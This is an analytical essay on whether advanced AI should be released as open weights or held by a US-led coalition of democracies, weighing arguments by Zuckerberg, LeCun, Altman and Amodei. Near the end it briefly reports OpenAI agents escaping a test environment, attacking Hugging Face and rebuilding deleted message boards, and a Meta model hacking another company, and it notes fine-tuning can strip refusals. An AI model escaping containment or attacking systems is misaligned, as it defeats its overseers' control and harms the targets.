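# Open-source advocates against control of advanced AI by any bloc

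## Open weights and the proposal for a democratic coalition

Companies that train large AI models have to decide how other people can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access. Meta, with its Llama models, and a number of Chinese companies have released models for anyone to download. At first this looked like a commercial choice influenced by scientific custom. As models grew more capable, it became a dispute about political power, over whether advanced AI is safest and most legitimate when anyone can run it or when a few companies, one state or an alliance of democracies control the most capable models and set the terms for everyone else.

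The best-known advocates of releasing model weights are Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that wide release lets larger actors check the power of smaller bad ones, and LeCun holds that no company or country should decide for everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have each proposed instead that democracies form a coalition, led by the United States, to keep the lead in AI. Much of the disagreement depends on the technical question of what a person receives when they download a model.

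### What a download hands over

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training, a long and expensive computation, sets these numbers. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that sit on top of a model's architecture and turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and a program to run them has the same working model as the developer.

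Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it with no account and no internet connection. An ordinary computer is enough for smaller models. In November 2026, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, on his laptop. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, so downloading the weights does not let a school do everything a cloud company can.

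The holder can also change the model by training it a little further on new examples (fine-tuning), at a small fraction of the original cost. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), counted this in favour of open weights, since small companies, researchers and nonprofits can adapt work that others have already done. It advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of the models then available. But the holder can use the same method to teach a model Vietnamese tax law or to make it answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

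A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up powers that a closed developer keeps, including the power to switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only way to comply at once was to switch both models off for all customers. The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken and, in explaining why, described other powers it has over its models. It blocks certain cybersecurity requests, so broadly that users have complained. It also monitors use and retains customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and shut them down.

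Releasing the weights ends all of these powers. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the directive could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic's own site, but copies already in Toronto or Shenzhen would have kept working. The developer has no log of what those copies do. It can sue people who break its licence conditions, but it cannot see a breach happen on somebody else's machine. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison reproduced. Security officials can cite the episode as a reason to want models that someone can recall, and their opponents can point to the foreign customers who had just experienced a recall.

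### Open-weight is not open-source

Advocates of release often say "open source" when they mean that the weights are available. Under the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. Because nobody can properly study or modify a system from its weights alone, the developer must also supply the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models do not meet this standard. Their users can run and adapt them but could not rebuild them, and often cannot find out what data they were trained on.

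The Open Source Initiative objects to the terms of Meta's Llama licences, an objection that does not depend on whether Meta publishes its training data. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* said that the Llama 2 licence restricted commercial use for some users and forbade some purposes altogether, whereas an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity. It said Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". A year later, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* found that the Llama 3 licences had kept those restrictions and added new ones, including the exclusion of people in the European Union.

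The Initiative gives a political reason for its rule. Under an open-source licence, developers and users have "sovereignty over the technology they use" and need not deal with anyone else first. Under the Llama licence, Meta still decided who could lawfully use the model and for what, although it had lost most of its practical means of enforcing those decisions.

### The proposal for a democratic coalition

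Altman made his case in a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed. Ma (2024) reports in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* that he described a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits, and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote. He warned that if authoritarian states took the lead, they could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons. The coalition he proposed would need strong security to protect its lead, far more data centres and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment, and new bodies to set norms for developing and deploying AI. In an Axios interview published the same day, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that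 Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

Pablo Chavez, a policy analyst and former Google Cloud executive, compared the Altman and Zuckerberg essays for the newsletter ChinaTalk. He quotes Altman's passage on rules for which chips, training data and code can go into data centres abroad, which suggests that some code may be too sensitive to leave the United States. Allies would get generous access and a part in development. China would get neither, though Altman did want to talk to Beijing about catastrophic risks. The plan included open models as a minor instrument of soft power. Chavez also points out that OpenAI makes its money by selling access to its models, so it benefits from guarding them, while Meta mostly uses models inside its own products and has reason to want them cheap and plentiful.

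In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set out the fullest early version of the idea, which he called an "entente strategy", a phrase he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND research institute. Under this strategy, which he offered as his "current guess", a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its advantage, which might be only temporary, partly for military superiority and partly as an incentive, sharing the benefits of AI with a widening circle of countries that agreed to support its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the worst adversaries would be better off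 giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain as everyone else.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, gave more attention than his earlier writing to the dangers on his own side. He still wanted a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, and still thought that refusing to sell chips to China was perhaps the most important single measure. But he ranked democracies with advanced AI second among the threats, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also listed AI companies. Repression has always needed many people willing to carry out orders, and AI could remove that need. He therefore wanted democracies to rule out using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and to put safeguards on autonomous weapons.

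Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out the most detailed terms for the coalition in June 2026. It proposed that members share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another, deny them to adversaries, defend one another, align their safety rules, and reject AI-powered repression as a condition of membership. Established democracies would join first, and less natural allies could follow if they met the standards. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and "ideally" the whole world would join. The proposal explicitly says that staying out should become steadily less attractive. In July, Amodei again called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. He also wanted tighter controls on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) but did not go as far as supporting a blanket ban on open-weight models, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war*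 (2026) reported.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that resembles the bargain company heads have put forward. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would offer other states a share of the benefits as a reason to join.

Several outlets reported that the heads of AI companies proposed the coalition to world leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays a CNBC story in which two unnamed people said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for it over lunch. Anthropic declined to comment and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond. The account is easy to believe about Amodei, since he had published the same proposal days earlier, but the claim about Hassabis rests on the unnamed sources.

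Altman asked on the record for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), his colleague Chris Lehane described something more like a coalition, a US-led forum of democratic countries whose standards would be a path to continued access to frontier models. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

### Why the coalition would be legitimate, and for whom

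Neither Altman nor Amodei sets his argument out step by step, but the claim to legitimacy comes to this:

1. Somebody will lead in advanced AI, and the leader will have great power over everyone else.
2. Democracies are the safest leaders, because their governments answer to voters, legislatures and courts.
3. The leading democracies would share the benefits with countries that accept reasonable terms.
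4. So a coalition of democracies may keep the lead and set those terms.

Altman mostly asserts the first premise, but Amodei argues for it. Amodei says that only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against AI-driven weapons and cyberattacks, and that whoever is ahead may pull further ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He also argues that under a balance of power, several states might hold each other off while each crushed dissent at home, since their populations would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. This is a strong objection to a balance among governments, but a weaker one to open-weight advocates, who propose to give those populations the models.

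The second premise is a comparison, so Amodei's worries about democracies do not refute it; a government that courts can restrain is still preferable to one they cannot. The third is a prediction about conduct, and the record of 2026 is mixed at best. The June directive cut off everyone who was not American, including Canadians and Germans. Newsday (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron, who wants democracies to work together and to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes, called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos on 1 July, after the controls had been lifted.

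Pax Silica, an existing American-led grouping on technology supply chains, gives a similar impression. According to an analysis by CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, the grouping did not include Canada or the European Union, and Washington was asking partners to coordinate export controls while letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. Amodei did not design any of this, and his company was subject to the directive, but his coalition would depend on the same government.

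Open-source advocates press hardest on the argument's final step, which assumes that answering to its own voters gives a government authority over people who are not its voters. Kenyans and Indonesians, for example, cannot vote out coalition governments that withhold a model or attach conditions to it. This is the starting point of LeCun's objection to any one country deciding for the rest, which people can share without favouring open weights. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, wants an international body with power to restrict the most dangerous systems, which is hardly the open-source position. But he also argues that rules are legitimate only if those who must comply had some part in shaping them, and notes that developing countries figure in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits.

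Amodei can reply that membership is voluntary and open to any state that meets the standards. This partly answers the objection, but the founders will have written the standards, and they intend to make states that refuse worse off. A better reply is that none of the available arrangements gives the Kenyan a vote, and that she has no vote in Meta's decisions about Llama either.

### Use, change and construction

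That reply works because the word "control" covers several different things, one of which is control over who can use a model. The developer of a closed model decides this, subject to its government, as customers found out in June 2026. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model and enough computing power can use it, whatever the licence says. A coalition could greatly widen access without releasing any weights by promising members a reliable supply, though members would have to rely on the governments behind the promise to keep it.

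Guaranteed access to a model does not guarantee the ability to change it. A ministry with dependable access to a closed model may be unable to retrain it on its own language or law, or to remove a restriction it considers foreign. With the weights, it can do both. If it also had a large budget and the code and information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for, it could in principle build its own version from scratch.

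Releasing weights does little to change who decides which models get built, what they are trained on, and which abilities and refusals they start with. Those decisions come before the release and belong to the very few who can pay for the training. Brookings cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion in US private AI investment for 2025, more than 23 times the figure reported for China (a figure that leaves out much state money), and expects five American companies to make over $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. LeCun told the AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI, that no single company or country should determine who can build on AI, adapt it or benefit from it. Published weights go a long way towards that goal, but the few organisations that can afford to train the next model will still decide what it is, unless others pool enough money, data and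 chips to train their own.

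## Zuckerberg's argument that wide release lets powers check each other

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released its Llama 3.1 405B model. He wrote much of the essay for developers, arguing that open models would be cheaper and easier to adapt. His political case takes up only a few paragraphs. It contains two arguments that depend on different premises, one about China and one about criminals and terrorists.

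Some people wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China could not have them. Zuckerberg thought this would fail because America's adversaries are skilled at espionage, a model that fits on a thumb drive is "relatively easy" to steal, and few technology companies do much to prevent theft. If China gets the weights anyway, he argued, closing the models shuts out only startups, universities and small businesses. It also slows the United States, whose advantage he sees as decentralised and open innovation.

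Zuckerberg argues that governments and large institutions can keep small actors from misusing AI, including those who might one day use it to devise new kinds of harm. He expects this to work as long as everyone has "similar generations of models", because the larger institutions can run them on far more chips than a criminal can. He cites Meta's own social networks as a precedent, where the company's stronger AI systems catch abusers who run weaker ones.

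### Would China steal the weights anyway?

Evidence from 2024 mostly supports Zuckerberg's view of the state of security. RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and concluded that adequate protection would need much more investment than the companies were on course to make. According to a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights and sets out five levels of defence. RAND also noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently. One of the cases it cites is the March 2023 leak of Meta's own LLaMA.

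Zuckerberg's claim that models that fit on a thumb drive are "relatively easy" to steal is less convincing. RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes and expected them to grow, which makes copying easier to notice and block. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a company can give them access through interfaces that resist copying. "Relatively easy" described companies' security practices in 2024, which they could have changed.

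Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the same weak security in 2024 by calling for the laboratories to be locked down. In *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the race to AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks), he compared their defences to those of a random startup. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, with vetted staff and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency. He also cited a security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still take the weights if it made them its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the odds down to single digits.

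That estimate helps Zuckerberg, at least while private companies are responsible for security. But he went from weak security to open release without considering the tradeoffs of stronger security. Aschenbrenner did consider them, and argued that even if security slowed research by 10%, the country would be far better off keeping the remaining 90% to itself than doing research at full speed and having everything stolen. Two years later, security still looked weak. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

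Publishing a model's weights would add risk even if they were certain to be stolen otherwise. A thief gets the weights at some expense and after some delay, and has good reason not to share them, while publication gives them to every government and criminal gang on the same day. Zuckerberg's argument about China doesn't address the gangs, so he needs his argument about misuse to cover them.

Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good. He worried that China would later steal a model that could do AI research on its own, just as such models began to improve one another quickly. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make such systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to rush with no margin. He thought research methods mattered even more than weights in the near term, and were worth as much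 to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. A company that publishes only weights does not hand over those methods. A later RAND report found the methods harder to protect than weights, but not impossible.

Zuckerberg's later writing counts against him here. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he wrote that AI companies copy one another within months and that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If so, security that delays a theft by six months is valuable too, yet his 2024 essay gave that delay no value. He could answer that he meant a commercial lead, since customers want the newest model. But the remark comes in a passage on American leadership, where he also warns that delaying American releases by a month could put that leadership at risk.

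### How similar the models are

The balance Zuckerberg describes requires open models to stay close to closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, so Zuckerberg was writing when the gap was unusually small. DeepSeek-R1, the next well-known open model on Raschka's list, was 130 days behind.

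Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. Misuse depends more on particular skills than on general ability, and open models lag further behind in hacking. Barry put that lag at six to seven months in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

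So "similar generations" is a fair description, with closed models three to seven months ahead. The lead may be larger because, as Raschka points out, companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release one. Aschenbrenner predicted that a few American laboratories would pull far ahead of both China and the open models once they stopped publishing their methods, unless those methods leaked. By public measures this has not happened, and theft of weights is not the only possible reason. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses Moonshot, among others, of training on the outputs of American models, which does not require access to their weights. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's view that keeping models closed does not contain their capabilities, but not to his view that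 those capabilities spread through theft.

The remaining gap also helps defenders, who can use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an open one as good. Zuckerberg says in the 2026 essay that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models, but they have that head start only because OpenAI, Anthropic and others keep their best models closed. If every leading company released its best weights on the first day, defenders would have to rely on their chips alone.

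### What more compute can and cannot do

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and a well-equipped defender stops 99.9% of them. Ten still succeed. To bring that down to one, the defender has to stop 99.99%. If the defender stops a share *p* of *N* attempts, then *N*(1 − *p*) get through. So if cheap models let attackers try ten times as often, the defender must cut its failure rate to a tenth to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

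The harm from ten successes in 10,000 attempts depends on what each one does. The comparison with social networks looks reassuring because Facebook's moderators would be doing very well if they missed only ten fake accounts in 10,000. But crippling ten hospitals would be a disaster, and one engineered epidemic could be worse than all ten attacks.

The sum counts every attack separately, which is unfair to Zuckerberg's argument when applied to software. A defender with more compute may find a flaw first, and a single patch then stops every attack that relied on that flaw, at least on systems whose owners install the patch. Zuckerberg makes this case in his 2026 essay, arguing that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its faults. He notes that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had just used such models to patch vulnerabilities after a security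 incident. In the long run, he expects AI to make most code verifiably secure.

Zuckerberg is much less sure about biology. He says there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and he would rather control physical materials and speed up the development of cures than restrict knowledge. If harmful cases begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is workable for a closed model, but with an open-weight model it can apply only to the next release, because nobody can recall the weights that contributed to the first case.

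Another difficulty is that greater compute can check dissidents as well as criminals. In a 2024 passage that the Linux news site LWN reproduced, Zuckerberg promised that open source would stop power from gathering in a few companies. Yet his account of misuse depends on large institutions staying stronger than everyone else. The Chinese state has far more compute than any gang or dissident in China. Open weights would give the dissident a model too, but if the side with more chips prevails, the secret police still win. His argument therefore also requires the better-equipped side to answer to courts and voters, which was the second premise of the case for a democratic coalition.

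By the same reasoning, the country that builds the most data centres has the advantage over other countries. Zuckerberg warned in 2026 that China was adding power plants and other infrastructure faster than the United States.

### An American lead with open weights

Zuckerberg disagreed with Altman about whether to close the models, but both wanted the United States and its allies to be ahead. He ends the 2024 essay's discussion of China by urging leading companies to work closely with the US government and its allies, so that they can make the most of new advances and keep a "sustainable first-mover advantage".

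In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg turns the older essay's remark about balance into a general theory. He had previewed it in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in late July, where he named "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). His best argument for it, which does not depend on theft or chips, is that people want incompatible things. A single superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would therefore have to put some people's values above others', and no technical fix could make it benevolent to everyone. He wants many systems, directed by many people, to compete and check one another instead.

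Zuckerberg imagines a world in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now. The example works partly because a courtroom has a judge, rules of evidence and two sides that take turns, none of which exist when a hacker attacks a hospital. His argument from values also proves less than he wants, since it rules out a monopoly but not a handful of closed companies with different outlooks. He himself counts the existence of several frontier laboratories as an extra safeguard.

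Zuckerberg's policies only partly follow this theory. He defends distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and he opposes restricting foreign open models, which he says would leave Americans with worse AI and centralise control of it. He would rather lift the restrictions on training data that he says hold American developers back. But he also says that export controls on chips have slowed foreign laboratories and should continue. He wants frontier companies to give the US government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access, and perhaps use the new models first for a while.

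Restricting chips while sharing models is consistent, since a border can stop chips much more easily than files. But the combination is hard to describe as a balance between equals. Foreign rivals may download the model, but American policy limits the hardware they can run it on, and in Zuckerberg's account, who can check whom depends on hardware. Amodei's coalition would keep both the best models and the chips, while Zuckerberg would give away some of the models but keep the advantage in chips.

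### If nobody controls the AI

A balance of power among people assumes that people direct the AI systems. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg concedes that this could fail once AI can improve itself. He writes that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory with 2% of the compute and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would have the equivalent of 200 units, against 98 for the rest of the world, so the others' larger share of chips would not protect them.

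He offers two ways out. Several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, though he doubts anyone could count on their systems being benevolent. Otherwise, Meta and like-minded companies must build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to ordinary people's goals. This plan hardly involves released weights, and it would make a few very large companies responsible for preserving the balance, which is odd for an argument against concentration.

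Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* makes the more basic objection that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds power, when the AI itself may not do what any holder wants. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points to OpenAI agents that had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, coordinating on message boards that they rebuilt after the company deleted them. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI, asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) what made Meta think that anyone could control something so much more capable than people.

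Zuckerberg replies that people won't hand their private affairs to an agent they don't trust, so by the time billions of people rely on such agents, their makers will have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people give it. This argument is weak because widespread use shows that a product is useful and that its failures have been tolerable so far, but not how the same system would behave once it could hide its failures or profit from them. Rival systems might catch a misbehaving one, as he hopes, but millions of copies of the same weights are poor checks on each other because they share any flaws in the original.

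### What Meta released, and why

Meta's commitment to openness seemed unsettled between the two essays. In July 2025 Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence and said the company would have to be selective about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). In April 2026 Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first model of a new family, and Epoch AI's records list that model as available only through Meta's servers. On the day of the August essay, the company released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. It also promised to open a version of its much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

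Meta kept that promise about nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it published the weights as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this as the promised model. It has 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that a person can run it at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. This is a serious release, but few households own such machines. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free, so, like the Llama licences, it would not satisfy the Open Source Initiative. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta ranked the model below Muse Wonder, released earlier the same week. Muse Wonder's weights were presumably not available, since Meta was calling Muse Spark Open the most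 capable American open-weight model.

The 2026 essay proposes giving superintelligence to everyone mostly as a service. Meta plans free personal agents for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more compute. The essay promises a private mode that even Meta cannot read. But users would still lose an agent that runs on Meta's servers if Meta or a government switched it off, as Anthropic's customers learned in June.

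Zuckerberg was candid in 2024 about why openness suited his company. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed system again. Meta would also benefit from any tools that outside developers built around Llama. Competition was so close that releasing one model gave rivals little advantage, and release cost Meta little revenue because it did not make its money by selling access to models. Some of these reasons have weakened, since Meta now offers paid access to its models and Zuckerberg says that two months' lead is very valuable. New reasons have also appeared. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Platformer's columnist adds that the essay's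 policies on chips, training data and distillation would all help Meta's business.

Mike Masnick, who has long argued for a decentralised internet, agrees with nearly everything Zuckerberg says about open models but does not trust him to deliver them. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he recalls that Facebook did more than any other company to replace an open web with a closed one, and sued people who tried to build on top of it. Masnick writes that Zuckerberg recognised the dangers of concentrated power at about the time Meta's own power stopped being the main concern. This history does not refute the argument for open models, but it is a reason to expect Meta to support them only while it is behind. Users can keep the copies of Muse Spark Open they already have, whatever Meta decides later, but they have no assurance that Meta will release its successor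 openly.

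## LeCun and open-weight developers on why no company or country should decide for everyone

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, also wants open models, but he isn't trying to help the United States win. He is more concerned with who will choose what everyone else reads than with who will be strong enough to check whom, which is Zuckerberg's focus. American companies worry him as much as Chinese ones. He made this argument to the UN Security Council on 19 December 2024 and again at the UN's Open Source Week on 23 June 2026. He has said the first speech "didn't go very far".

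### Who edits the assistant

LeCun's argument starts from how people get information. In the 2026 keynote, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that people already ask AI assistants questions they once took to a library. He expects phones and smart glasses to carry assistants that hear, and eventually see, whatever their owners do. People would then get nearly all their information through AI.

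He adds that no AI system is unbiased, because somebody has to choose the text a model learns from and the answers that training rewards, and there is no neutral way to do either. Asked whether a farmer may sell land that her clan also claims, a model trained mostly on American text will probably start from individual ownership, which is a defensible but rather American assumption. If a handful of companies in the United States and China supply everyone's assistants, their defaults will spread worldwide, whether or not the companies intend it. LeCun considers this dangerous for languages, cultures and democracy.

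LeCun's remedy relies on the two stages in which companies build an assistant. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained in 2024 that a developer first trains a general base model and then fine-tunes it for a particular use. He wants the base to be free, open and trained on cultural material in every language, at data centres around the world. Anyone could then tune an assistant from it, and there would be as many assistants as there are newspapers. People could use several assistants, just as readers who can't make any one newspaper neutral can read several. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him at the 2026 meeting.

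In 2024 LeCun cited 85,000 open models derived from Llama as a sign of the variety openness brings. But they all start from a base that Meta trained on data it chose. The best open-weight models of December 2026 still come from China and the United States. Releasing them lets other countries alter defaults that someone else set.

The comparison with the press also assumes a free press. At the 2024 Council meeting, the Russian delegate wanted algorithms to reflect the "cultural and national specifics of each civilization", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. A ministry in Moscow could tune an open model to repeat the government's account of the war in Ukraine, and an exiled newspaper could tune the same model to contradict it, but the police would strongly influence which version Russians could safely use. LeCun's plan might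 well produce variety between countries without guaranteeing it within each country.

### What a democratic coalition leaves out

Amodei's coalition is meant to keep the most powerful AI away from governments that would use it to conquer or repress. It does much less about bias. If Kenya joined, met every standard and received cheap, reliable access, Kenyans would still use a model whose training text and refusals an American company had chosen. American elections restrain the American government, but they don't improve the model's knowledge of Kenyan issues such as land disputes.

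Under Amodei's June 2026 terms, members could also buy chips freely and train their own models, though few could afford to compete. The coalition could go further and require companies to give members the weights, or at least the means to retrain a model. That would address much of LeCun's objection, but only for members. In 2024, Algeria's representative asked the Security Council for international bodies in which developing countries would be "equal architects" of the rules, which neither the coalition nor open weights would provide.

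LeCun's argument also does not address Amodei's main worry, because a wide choice of assistants would not help stop a hostile state's drones or cyberattacks.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that customers who depend on an American provider can lose access to its models by government order. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The order applied only to these two models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

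The government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms back into Mythos in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

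LeCun responded at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris while the ban was still in force. He compared it to banning the printing press and summed up his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", as Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. He also doubted that the ban would have much effect in the end. The printing press is a poor comparison because the government was concerned about a model's ability to find flaws in software, whereas a book can't carry out what it describes.

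The episode is good evidence for the narrower claim that an elected government can cut off its allies' citizens overnight without consulting them. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) went further, arguing that the American view of digital sovereignty "closely mirrors the Chinese approach" of state control. That seems overstated, because Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding and the government withdrew it in under three weeks.

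The Fable episode is weaker evidence about bias. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick described the talks with Anthropic as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which closely resembles what LeCun fears. But the conditions in Lutnick's letter concern security, and none of them cover what Fable says about history or religion.

### The developers' own reasons

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, opposed proposals to license the development of powerful models in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. His argument does not assume that AI is harmless. Howard reasoned that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against every misuse, any more than a computer maker can prevent every misuse of a computer. A company could therefore prevent misuse only by keeping outsiders away from the model itself and offering them a narrow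 service. Its staff, and anyone who stole the model, would still have full access, and their advantage over everyone else would grow as AI became more powerful. Howard feared that this would undo the Enlightenment's spread of knowledge and power, and he preferred to regulate harmful uses.

Howard's argument is better than the printing press comparison because it gets stronger as AI improves, but so does the case against it. If the full model gives its holders a dangerous advantage, publishing it gives that advantage to people who want to do harm. Howard has to assume that the many who would use it for defence can contain those people, and Zuckerberg's account had the same weakness.

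Other open developers put more weight on commerce and independence. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told a US House committee in 2023 that openness spreads the economic gains of AI to small companies and makes developers more accountable. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave almost entirely apolitical reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy protects a lead only briefly and that publishing work earns respect and helps keep good engineers.

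Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, holds the view closest to LeCun's. He wants AI "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations", according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. Mistral's open weights let customers run and adapt its models without anyone else's permission, which is much of what people mean by AI sovereignty. But Mensch admits that Mistral does not yet have the best language models. According to the same article, an Estonian study ranked Mistral's top model around 47th of 60 at filtering out Russian disinformation. A French civil servant could therefore still get Russian propaganda from a Mistral assistant, even if no foreign government could switch it off.

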